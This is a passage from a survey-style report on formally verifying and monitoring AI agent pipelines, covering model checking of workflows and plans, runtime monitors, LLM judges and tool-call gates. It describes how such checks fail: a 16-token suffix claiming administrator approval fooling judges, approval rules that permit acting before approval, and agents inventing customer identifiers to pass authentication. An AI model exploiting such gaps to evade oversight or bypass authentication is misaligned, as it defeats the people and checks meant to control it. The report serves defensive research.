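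A parser can satisfy a no-crash contract and still always return the wrong supplier. Proving that results are correct requires a specification of what the program should compute, and the project produced one for zlib, a compression library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950.

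The no-crash proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget and a modelled version of Linux. OpenNET lists threads, dynamically loaded libraries and faulty hardware among the remaining risks. Many company servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, again with its libraries built in. Because both projects verify compiled code, neither has to trust the compiler.

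Claude searched for a proof for each library separately, which the undecidability theorems do not rule out. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs where the search failed. OpenNET puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines for the project. Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding it, so a company can reuse a library's contract without repeating the search.

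AI models can also help check the orchestrator. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a Claude model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of concurrent events). Tolmach and Klaus consider this an effective way to find bugs but note that it does not prove the code correct. They think that writing the right specification and choosing the right abstractions have become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easier to produce.

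Many agent tools are online services whose code the pipeline's owner cannot inspect or prevent from changing. The safest model treats such a service as an oracle too. If the orchestrator checks each response and rejects any that breaks the contract, a model can assume that accepted responses satisfy the contract. These checks do not justify assuming that a payment service sent money only once, because its response may not reveal a second transfer.

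## Experiments that model-check agent plans and workflows

The hardness theorems concern worst cases, so experiments are needed to show how large the models of actual agent systems are and whether a checker can search them. Most published experiments check a single workflow or plan, and their models are tiny. Models reach millions of states only when several agents run at the same time, and checkers did not finish searching some of these.

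### Workflow graphs taken from agent frameworks

Many developers define their workflows in a framework such as LangGraph, so their code already contains the graph that a model checker needs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents extractors that convert workflows from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) into a common format. Each node is labelled by type, such as language-model call, tool, router or human step, and edges lead to the possible next steps. Writing the same model by hand for the model checker SPIN takes about 60 lines for an email assistant with eight nodes.

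Their tool, Agentproof, runs six structural checks on the graph, including checks for nodes without an outgoing edge and exits that no path reaches. It checks temporal rules by searching the product of the graph and a monitor, as in the ten-node payment workflow.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each and deliberately included typical mistakes. Agentproof found structural defects in five of them. In one, an email assistant could draft replies to normal-priority messages but had no edge from drafting to sending. In another, agents took turns in a brainstorming session that could never end. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step, which is a problem only if the task calls for one. They report a precision of 0.75 for the human-step check, with one false positive, which implies that the ten workflows included three clear violations and six arguable cases.

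They also checked 15 temporal rules, and the largest product had 24 states. Even at this size, the search found a path on which one workflow drafted an email with no review step afterward. Testing had missed this because none of the workflow's ten random runs took that path.

The paper's headline timing, under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, covers only the structural checks, which took 0.04 milliseconds on 50 nodes and 104.7 milliseconds on 5,000. Xavier and colleagues also timed monitors on recorded events, at about 247,000 events per second, but they did not time the product search. It would probably be fast too, since a three-state monitor and a 5,000-node graph have at most 15,000 state-node pairs. On large graphs, the running time of the structural checks grows faster than linearly. They took 26 times longer on 5,000 nodes than on 1,000, which Xavier and colleagues attribute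 to two checks that scan the edges inefficiently.

### What a passed workflow check leaves open

Agentproof recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for words such as "human" in the node's name. It would treat a node called "approval desk" as a language-model call and report a missing human step. More dangerously, it could count a language-model node called "summarise human feedback" as a human step. Apart from this, the extractors made no mistakes on 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for framework objects instead of code from real projects.

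The rule language has seven forms, some of which are weaker than they look. In ordinary LTL, "whenever a happens, b eventually follows" is a liveness property, but Agentproof's monitor reports a violation only if a happens again before b. A workflow that drafts one email and sends it without a review therefore satisfies the rule "*draft* → F *review*". The example policy labelled "deploy approval" is "*deploy* → F *approve*", which allows the agent to deploy before getting approval.

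The grammar permits "not" only in rules of the form "a never happens", so an author cannot write ¬*pay* W *approve* directly. An optional structural check approximates this rule by deleting all human steps from the graph and testing whether the payment node is still reachable. If it isn't, every path to a payment passes through a human step. But a workflow that pays after the desk has refused would also pass this check.

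Agentproof also treats every branch as possible, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

### Checking a plan before the agent carries it out

Some agents have no fixed workflow and write a new plan for each request. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. It builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model sees only the trusted request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second language model, which cannot call tools, extracts data from untrusted text.

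CaMeLoT translates the program into a transition system for the model checker nuXmv and checks CTL rules about the order of tool calls and the taint of their arguments. A plan with three calls in a row becomes a model with five states: one before the first call, one for each call and one at the end. If a rule fails, the language model that wrote the plan receives a description of the counterexample and writes a new version.

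CaMeL itself checks each tool call just before it happens. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as rules about the plan. The others depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. Nikolaou and colleagues then ran both systems on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it worked | 42 |
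| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| The plan worked only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| The plan worked only under CaMeL | 7 |
| The plan failed to do the task under both | 22 |

The two systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks, excluding the last row. None of the tasks contained a prompt injection, so the comparison does not measure protection against attackers.

A second experiment used an agent that handles alerts in a security operations centre. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan with eight tool calls, in which the agent examines the alert, confirms which computer is affected, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the computer and closes the ticket. They then wrote seven CTL rules and, for each rule, a version of the plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that passed tainted data to a tool. The researchers had expected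 this, because the other six rules concern the order of calls or later obligations, which CaMeL's checks of single calls cannot naturally express. In a further test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four unsafe plans, for example after a prompt told it to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT caught them all.

The safe plan has no branches or loops, so its model has only one run, and a short script could check the rules by reading the calls in order. The experiment shows that the rules catch the intended mistakes, but it does not test how well the search scales. Nikolaou and colleagues report neither state counts nor running times for nuXmv.

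The approval rule in this experiment is also weaker than its description, "human approval before strong action". Its formula only requires the plan to have called the tool that requests approval. The safe plan calls this tool but never checks the answer, so it could isolate the computer after a refusal, unless the tool itself stops the run.

### Loops, and rules that some run must satisfy

CaMeLoT models each loop as a free choice between making another pass and exiting, which is sound for prohibitions but causes predictable false alarms. The program that asks two approvers in a loop and then pays would fail the payment rule, because the model includes a run that skips the loop. CaMeLoT then prompts the language model to change the plan, even though the plan was correct, whereas counterexample-guided refinement would add detail to the model of the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues expect such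 a false alarm to add little work, often a single round of repair.

Loops cause more trouble for liveness rules. One of the security rules requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it creates. If a plan opens a ticket, loops over a list of attachments and then closes the ticket, the model also contains a run that stays in the loop forever. The rule fails for this correct plan unless the model includes only runs in which every loop ends.

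CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, and some of these say that a run of a certain kind must exist. For example, a user might ask the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious. The derived rule is

AG(*check* ⇒ EF *change*),

which means that after every check, changing the password must remain possible. But CaMeLoT's model ignores the conditions on branches. A plan that changes the password only if the number of transactions is negative would satisfy the rule in the model, although it can never change the password. As with any over-approximation, success on an EF rule proves nothing about the real plan, and for the password rule, which combines AG with EF, a failure is inconclusive too.

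Nikolaou and colleagues tested the derived rules on 20 cases, each with one correct and one incorrect plan written by hand, and CaMeLoT judged all 40 plans correctly. Only six cases used EF, and so few hand-written plans cannot show how often an impossible branch would cause the checker to give a wrong result in practice. This weakness mainly affects usefulness, because the EF rules test whether a plan can do what the user asked, whereas the prohibitions apply to all paths.

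### When a language model writes the model, or the tool checks only a log

CaMeLoT translates plans with ordinary code, whereas in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) a language model writes both the transition system and the LTL formula, and the model checker NuSMV checks whether the system satisfies the formula. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 96.3% for GPT-5 on plans from the PlanBench benchmark. NuSMV's verdict is exact for the transition system that the language model wrote, but Dantas and colleagues report that nobody has verified whether the generated systems mean the same as the plans.

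*AgentVerify* (2026) describes its method as LTL model checking and offers 23 rule templates over about 120 abstract states. However, the component it evaluates checks logs of completed runs. Each log contains a single run, so checking it takes time linear in the log's length and does not cover runs that did not happen.

The test set has 15 synthetic scenarios of 8 to 42 steps each. The log checker was 86.67% accurate, compared with 80% for the best alternative. If each scenario counts once, that is 13 correct verdicts against 12, a difference of one scenario. An exact log checker's errors can come only from mislabeled events, formulas that do not express the intended rule, or software faults. Dantas and colleagues place *AgentVerify* among the 12 studies in their review with a high risk of bias.

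### Several agents at the same time

Concurrent agents produce much larger models. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of a team's task and designs a protocol for it. The protocol specifies the agents, the locks they share (a lock lets only one agent use a resource at a time) and the messages they exchange. TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+, then searches every order of events. Where an agent must decide something, the protocol leaves the choice open and TLC explores every option, as in the oracle treatment.

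TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that the agents never reach a deadlock (a state in which none of them can continue), and that no locks or unread messages remain when all agents have finished. These are all safety properties. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because valid protocols may run forever, for example when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft.

The 48 tasks involve three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst had stopped after answering one request from each researcher, but the reviewer then asked a researcher for revisions that needed new figures. The researcher was waiting for the analyst, the reviewer was waiting for the researcher, and the editor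 was waiting for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched all 7.7 million states of the protocol and found no violation.

Three of the task families use only locks, which makes the growth of the state space easy to see. In two of these families, each agent has one lock:

| Agents and locks | States, shared codebase | States, dining philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 525 | 336 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
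| 7 | 2.1 million | 867,000 |

In the classic dining philosophers problem, each agent needs both neighbouring locks to proceed. Each additional agent and its lock multiply the number of states by about eight in the first family and seven in the second. This growth, measured on protocols that a language model wrote, is the state explosion that the theorems on composition describe.

The final check took less than a minute for every task, with a median below one second. The three slowest tasks, at 45 to 57 seconds, are all among the five with more than two million states, although Xia and colleagues conclude that verification time does not track the number of states. Within that group of five, tasks with more states did not always take longer, since the 57-second task has 2.1 million states and the 45-second task has 7.7 million.

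If the number of states in the first family keeps growing at the same rate, ten agents would produce about a billion states. At the speeds TLC reached on those two tasks, the search would take roughly two to eight hours, if the states fit in memory or on disk. With fifteen agents, it would take more than six years. Xia and colleagues used breadth-first search, so partial-order reduction or decision diagrams might make it feasible to check more agents.

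### Searches that did not finish

The times of under a minute apply to the protocols that finally passed. Xia and colleagues also recorded 29 failed attempts. In five of them, all on tasks from the hardest level, TLC ran out of time. The remedy was either to allow fewer waiting messages or to simplify how agents retry after a failure. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying the retries makes the search smaller but can also remove behaviour that the task needs. If it does, the proof covers a simpler protocol than the one the task called for.

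Xia and colleagues also repeated the check for the five hard tasks with the most message channels, limiting each queue to three, five and seven messages and each search to 300 seconds. Four tasks passed at all three queue limits. The fifth, a manufacturing task with seven agents and 16 channels, timed out at every limit, including the default of three, although the main results list it as verified with 775,000 states. They link the timeout to their earlier finding that some hard tasks need a lower queue limit or simpler retries.

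For the four tasks that passed, the higher limits add no evidence. TLC reports a violation if any queue exceeds its limit. If it finds none with a limit of three, no queue ever holds more than three messages, so raising the limit cannot add reachable states. The search with a limit of three is stronger evidence than an ordinary bounded check because its result also holds for every higher limit.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reached the limits of TLC with even fewer agents. The study models agents that read shared memory, spend seconds or minutes generating text, and then write their results. The data can change while the agents generate text, so a payment assistant might pay an amount that another agent has corrected since the assistant read it. Khan also models agents that call a tool after its removal, build on a step the system has since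 undone, or have their actions take effect in the wrong order.

TLC found an example of each problem with at most two agents, two memory cells and four operations. The example of outdated data has only five states. Khan points out that such examples also exist in every larger system, because the additional agents can stay idle. Finding no problem in a small system, however, does not rule one out in a larger system. The largest completed search, for a model of agents writing code in parallel, covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds with two agents and three operations. With three agents and a budget of six or nine operations, TLC passed 150 million states without finding a violation and had not finished after ten minutes. Khan does not count these two searches as proofs.

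For stronger guarantees, Khan used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to prove 274 statements about programs that detect or prevent the problems. These proofs use invariants, so state explosion does not limit them, but somebody has to find the invariants.

*Token Coherence* (2026) models three agents that share one document, which gives about 2,400 states. Its author expects the rules to hold for ten agents as well, because the agents are symmetric, but does not claim to have verified this.

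Longer searches are possible on larger computers. In *EPIC* (2026), which concerns network protocols rather than AI agents, a TLA+-based checker covered 439 million distinct states in 146 minutes on a workstation with 75 processor cores. Ten minutes is therefore the experimenter's choice rather than a limit of the technology. But where each additional agent multiplies the number of states by eight, a computer 57 times as fast can handle only about two more agents in the same time.

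### From a verified protocol to running agents

A proof about a protocol applies to the running agents only if they follow the protocol. CaMeLoT largely meets this condition because CaMeL's interpreter executes the plan that nuXmv checked. In TraceFix, each agent receives its part of the protocol as text in its prompt. A monitor rejects messages and lock requests that the protocol does not declare but doesn't enforce the order of steps.

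Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks with the language model GPT-5 mini. Although the verified protocols contain no deadlock, 8.8% of 432 runs ended in a deadlock or a livelock, where agents stay busy without making progress. The deadlocks arose when agents departed from the prescribed order. When software managed all locks and messages for the agents, the rate fell to 4.5%. But the share of runs that met every objective also fell, from 81.5% to 44.7%, because the agents could no longer adapt when a tool failed.

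Verification still helped in a comparison on 15 tasks, where the agents received either a protocol that had passed TLC or an earlier version that had failed. The share of deadlocks and livelocks was 14.1% with the verified protocols and 31.1% with the versions that had failed.

Engineers can also test whether errors found in a model occur in real software. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a protocol through which an agent sends commands to a running program and reads its replies. Two independent model checkers found that the protocol violates five of seven properties without its safety rules and none with them. Tests on real processes without a language model then reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events when the corresponding rule was missing.

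### How the model sizes compare with the theorems

The following table gives the largest search that each study completed:

| Study | What the model covers | Largest completed search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | One workflow and one rule | 24 states | Not measured |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | One plan | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Token Coherence* | Three agents, one document | About 2,400 states | Not given |
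| Xia and colleagues | Up to seven agents | 7.7 million states | 45 seconds |
| Khan | Two agents, one memory cell | 9.3 million states | 38 seconds |

The payment assistant with its monitor has at most 4,423,680 states, which is within this range. At the speeds in these experiments, TLC would take about 20 seconds to two minutes to search them all.

These results show that exhaustive checking is feasible for models of this size, but they do not test the worst-case bounds, which concern whole families of pipelines. Most of the studies check one small model at a time, and the researchers chose the models. When a search took too long, Xia and colleagues simplified the protocol. This makes sense in engineering, but it removes the hard cases from the final results. Only the lock-based tasks come close to a scaling experiment, and their state spaces grow exponentially.

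Dantas and colleagues see the length of plans as the main obstacle. They estimate that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, while realistic programming tasks can take hundreds. Their review does not include TraceFix or CaMeLoT. But length alone need not make a plan hard to check. In CaMeLoT's translation, a plan with 500 consecutive calls would have 502 states. Parallel activities and stored facts multiply the number of states. A long task is also hard to verify in advance if the agent chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last, because there is no complete plan to check.

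## Measurements on running agents: sampled traces, monitors and mistranslated rules

A program can check an agent's record of events while the agent works, even if the agent has no complete plan. This runtime monitoring avoids state explosion because a run is in only one composed state at a time, however many states the pipeline could reach.

### The cost of checking one run

The stricter payment rule, G(*pay* ⇒ (¬*new* S *approve*)), requires a new approval for each request. Its monitor needs a single bit s, which records whether the desk has approved anything since the latest request. The bit starts at 0, and each event t updates it:

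sₜ = *approve*ₜ ∨ (¬*new*ₜ ∧ sₜ₋₁)

The run breaks the rule at the first event where *pay* is true and s is 0:

| Event | *new* | *approve* | *pay* | *pay* | *new* | *pay* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s after the event | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, violation |

Longer rules about the past need one such bit for each temporal operator, and processing each event takes time proportional to the length of the rule. Checking a rule with 20 operators against a log of a million events therefore takes about 20 million elementary steps, while memory stays at 20 bits.

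Rules about the future need a different method. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the run must satisfy. An event with neither payment nor approval leaves ¬*pay* W *approve* unchanged. An approval turns it into "true", and an unapproved payment turns it into "false". Alamdari and colleagues prove that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is correct for every possible continuation, provided the events are labelled correctly.

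Progression can miss a violation that has already become inevitable. The formula G p ∧ F ¬p is contradictory from the start, but as long as p holds, each rewriting step returns the same formula and the verdict stays open. To report every violation at the earliest moment, a monitor must decide whether any continuation satisfies the remaining formula, which is PSPACE-complete. Building an automaton in advance does this work before the run, but the automaton can be enormous. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) compares the two approaches on 4,471 formula-trace pairs, with 500 events per trace. Progression was generally faster for formulas of size above about 1,000.

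Rules with variables take more computation to check. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks rules such as "the agent must eventually close every file it opens" by substituting each file name in the log into the rule. A log with 100 file names produces 100 formulas, and a rule about pairs of files produces 10,000.

Checking sampled runs takes little computation because it ignores all other runs. If 300 independent test runs contain no violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. A model checker finds a violation that occurs once in a million runs as readily as a common one, provided that the model contains it.

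### Language models as judges of a log

Developers often ask a language model to read the log and decide whether the agent followed the rules, instead of writing a monitor. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a method in which the language model only labels what happens at each step and progression checks the order of events. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or carried out science experiments in simulated environments. Even small models used as labellers achieved higher F1 scores than the largest models judging alone.

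Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that their errors came more from tracking the order of events than from recognising them. The reference verdicts came from progression with perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower the combined method's score.

A second experiment removed the labelling problem altogether. Each step described random shapes, colours, numbers and animals, and the judge had to decide whether A eventually occurs and B occurs at some point after it. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time. Alamdari and colleagues varied three things:

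- **The gap between A and B**, from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten and fell almost to chance. Frontier models remained accurate on this rule but deteriorated on a more deeply nested one.
- **The number of rules to judge at once**, from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as rules were added, again for frontier models mainly on the nested rule.
- **The number of objects described at each step.** The extra objects were irrelevant to the rule, but they reduced accuracy in the same pattern.

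The judges had no tools and could not write code. The auditing comparison included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably handle longer gaps. But a monitor has no limit on gap length, because it stores the same bit however many events pass.

### Does complexity stop one agent from checking another?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that failures of this kind are unavoidable for hard enough tasks. A transformer that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs about N² · d operations regardless of the task. The time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) shows that for any given time limit, some problems need more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n < N that takes n³ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".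 They add that checking an answer is often as hard as finding it, so a second agent cannot check the first. Their main example is proving that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. They also mention model checking and its state explosion.

The argument wrongly applies the limit on computation in one pass through the network to a whole answer. A model makes another pass for every token it generates, so it can spread a long calculation over many tokens by writing down intermediate results. Sikka and Sikka reply that each pass of a reasoning model has the same limit and that token budgets are far too small for many tasks. But the limit on each pass does not limit the total computation across passes. Token budgets are too small for tasks that need exponentially many steps, but this restricts the size of the instances an agent can handle,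 not the kind of task.

Their examples also treat the running time of one algorithm as the minimum for the problem. If a prompt contains two n × n matrices, its length N is at least 2n² tokens. Ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³ steps, which is less than N^1.5 and well within the supposed limit of N². Checking a product takes even fewer steps. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that one can test whether AB = C by picking a random vector x of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. This takes on the order of n² steps, and a wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions reduce the risk to about one in a million. For the 20 cities, a dynamic programming algorithm from 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps.

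An agent can also write a model of the payment assistant and pass it to a model checker, which needs at most a few minutes to search the 4,423,680 combined states. The number of operations the language model performs per token does not affect that search. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model.

The PSPACE-hardness of composed reachability limits every model checker in the worst case, whether an agent or a human engineer runs it. This gives no reason to think that agents in particular cannot check each other. A more practical danger is that the agent writes an inaccurate model, and the verdict may then not apply to the real pipeline.

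### Markov chains learned from past runs

A monitor for the payment rule reacts only when a violation is about to happen. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict violations earlier with a discrete-time Markov chain, a transition system that gives each transition a probability depending only on the current state. An expert chooses yes/no predicates, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and every combination that makes sense becomes a state. The tool then counts transitions in recorded runs. If nᵢ recorded transitions leave state i and nᵢⱼ of them lead to state j, the usual smoothed estimate is

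P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα),

where kᵢ is the number of possible successors of i. The small constant α prevents the chain from treating a transition as impossible merely because nobody has recorded it.

During a run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In driving simulations, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but agents completed fewer tasks than when they were prompted again.

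Wang and colleagues also give a "probably approximately correct" analysis, which relates the number of recorded runs to the accuracy of the chain. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sense of the scale. To estimate one transition probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent departures from that state. An error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400. In one example from Wang and colleagues, 31 of 184 departures from "stove off, agent in kitchen" lead to "stove on", or 16.85%. By the same inequality, the true figure could be ten percentage points higher or lower.

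More data does not correct a poor choice of states. An agent's next step depends on its history, so an assistant that has failed to pay three times may behave differently from one trying for the first time. If the predicates do not distinguish these cases, the chain averages them. Alamdari and colleagues avoid learning a chain by sampling the language model's own possible continuations for the next three steps. For every model and environment they tested, at least one way of intervening based on these predictions reduced violations. But sampling easily misses rare events. If a continuation has a probability of 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of five samples will include it.

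If the chain is written out in full, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is easy to calculate. It is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for states with no path to one. For every other state, it is the average of the successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state, and standard elimination solves m equations in about m³ steps. PCTL, the logic that Wang and colleagues use for their queries, replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with probabilities. Checking a PCTL formula without step limits takes one such calculation per subformula, so it runs in polynomial time.

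Other versions of the problem are harder. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1995 that LTL checking is PSPACE-complete on Markov chains and 2EXPTIME-complete when the model also contains nondeterministic choices. The complexity again depends on whether the input is the state graph or a shorter description of it, since 30 predicates can produce a billion states. Even deciding whether a violation has a probability above zero, which only requires checking whether a path to it exists, is PSPACE-complete when the input is a list of components.

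Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain from a language model's token probabilities. Starting from a prompt, their tool selects the most likely next tokens until they cover a share α of the probability or it has selected k tokens. It repeats this up to a fixed text length and sends all remaining probability to a terminal state. A user can then calculate, for example, the probability that the text becomes biased according to an automatic measure.

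With k = 3, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts of ten tokens and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Coverage also shrinks with length. If the tool keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, it covers 35% of the total probability at ten tokens and 12% at twenty. If it calculates a probability of zero for ten tokens, the true probability could therefore be as high as 65%.

### What past runs reveal about an attacker

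A probability estimated from past runs depends on the inputs those runs received. If only one invoice in 10,000 contained hidden instructions, a learned chain will give the resulting violation a very low probability. But an attacker who finds wording that works can put it in every invoice. Smoothing does not solve this, because the probability it gives to an unseen transition depends on α and the number of recorded runs, not on what the attacker will do.

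Ray derived a bound for a gate that blocks a tool call when a language model's risk score is too high. Suppose past violations are representative of future ones, and the developer sets the threshold so that at most a share δ of runs become unsafe. An attacker then changes a limited number of tokens in the text that the judge reads, which raises the chance of missing a violation by at most η at each of H steps. The share of unsafe runs is at most

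min{1, δ + Hη}.

With δ = 5% and η = 20 percentage points, the bound reaches 100% after five steps, so it guarantees nothing. An increase of that size is realistic. When Ray added a 16-token suffix claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

Even without an attacker, meeting the guarantee can mean blocking most harmless instructions. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge and a target of missing at most 10% of violations, the calibrated threshold blocked 78% of harmless instructions. At a target of 5%, the thresholds for all 23 judges blocked everything, because the data contained too few examples of violations.

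A more cautious model keeps probabilities for the parts of the pipeline that nobody is manipulating and treats the attacker's choices as nondeterministic. The checker then calculates the highest violation probability any sequence of those choices can produce. The result no longer depends on how often past attackers made each choice, but the remaining probabilities still need to be accurate.

### Gates on live agents

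A gate that enforces a fixed rule needs no probabilities. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a compiler that turns a written company policy into such a gate. A language model extracts candidate rules, and ordinary code checks them before use. During a run, the gate decides within microseconds without calling a language model. Yu and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written policy, and counted violations among calls that change data:

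| Domain and agent | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Compliant calls, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 119 and 113 |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 423 and 542 |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 54 and 26 |

In the first row, the gate removed nearly all violations and left the number of compliant calls almost unchanged. Part of the 66.3% comes from a strict reading of the policy's clause on user confirmation, and a more lenient reading reduces it to 36.8%. The violations that remain with the gate come from differences between the compiled rules and the reference rules used for scoring.

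Blocking forbidden actions can also help agents finish their tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand for the airline domain, and the success rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds. Without gates, 78% of failures had left wrong data in the database with no error message, for example after a forbidden cancellation. When a gate blocks a call, the agent is told why and can try something else.

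Nearly all the improvement came from the gate for cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another of the four gates was right only 5% of the time. The gates added little in the retail domain, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests.

Ray's experiments used judges instead of fixed rules and had a less favourable result. He ran an agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 episodes of AgentDojo under each condition:

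| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks largely because it blocked most calls. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

Ray also compared gated and ungated runs of the same 389 tasks. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. A blocked call changes what the agent does next, so developers cannot predict a gate's effect by applying it to old logs and have to rerun the agent with the gate in place.

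### Safe actions and finished tasks

The review by Dantas and colleagues highlights an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and complete in most settings. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A verifier examined each proposed action and could send it back for revision. Agents rarely recovered after a rejection. Their success rate in episodes with at least one intervention was 21% at best and close to zero in the complex retail tasks. The checks increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

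This experiment did not test strict blocking, because the system carried out the last proposal after three rejected attempts. The verifier was also the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. Many apparent successes were unsafe because the agent had invented a customer's identifier to get past authentication. Sah and colleagues describe the 94% both as a share of non-compliant actions and as a share of episodes. The low rate of safe success may partly reflect agents that could not do these tasks compliantly with or without a verifier.

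The experiment shows that a high interception rate is not evidence that an agent can still do its job. But the results of Reddy and colleagues show that blocking does not always reduce success. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a four-level scale from medical research. Seven claims, including the one based on Sah and colleagues, received the lowest grade, "very low", mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The two claims graded "moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write syntactically correct LTL formulas more than 90% of the time. Even these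 grades are generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high", whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low".

### Rules that do not match the policy

A syntactically correct formula can still express the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, language models' translations had the intended meaning in only 24.8% of cases for GPT-4o without special training and 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model. The benchmark uses PDDL, a language for describing the starting situation and goal of a planning problem, so these figures do not measure errors in LTL safety rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

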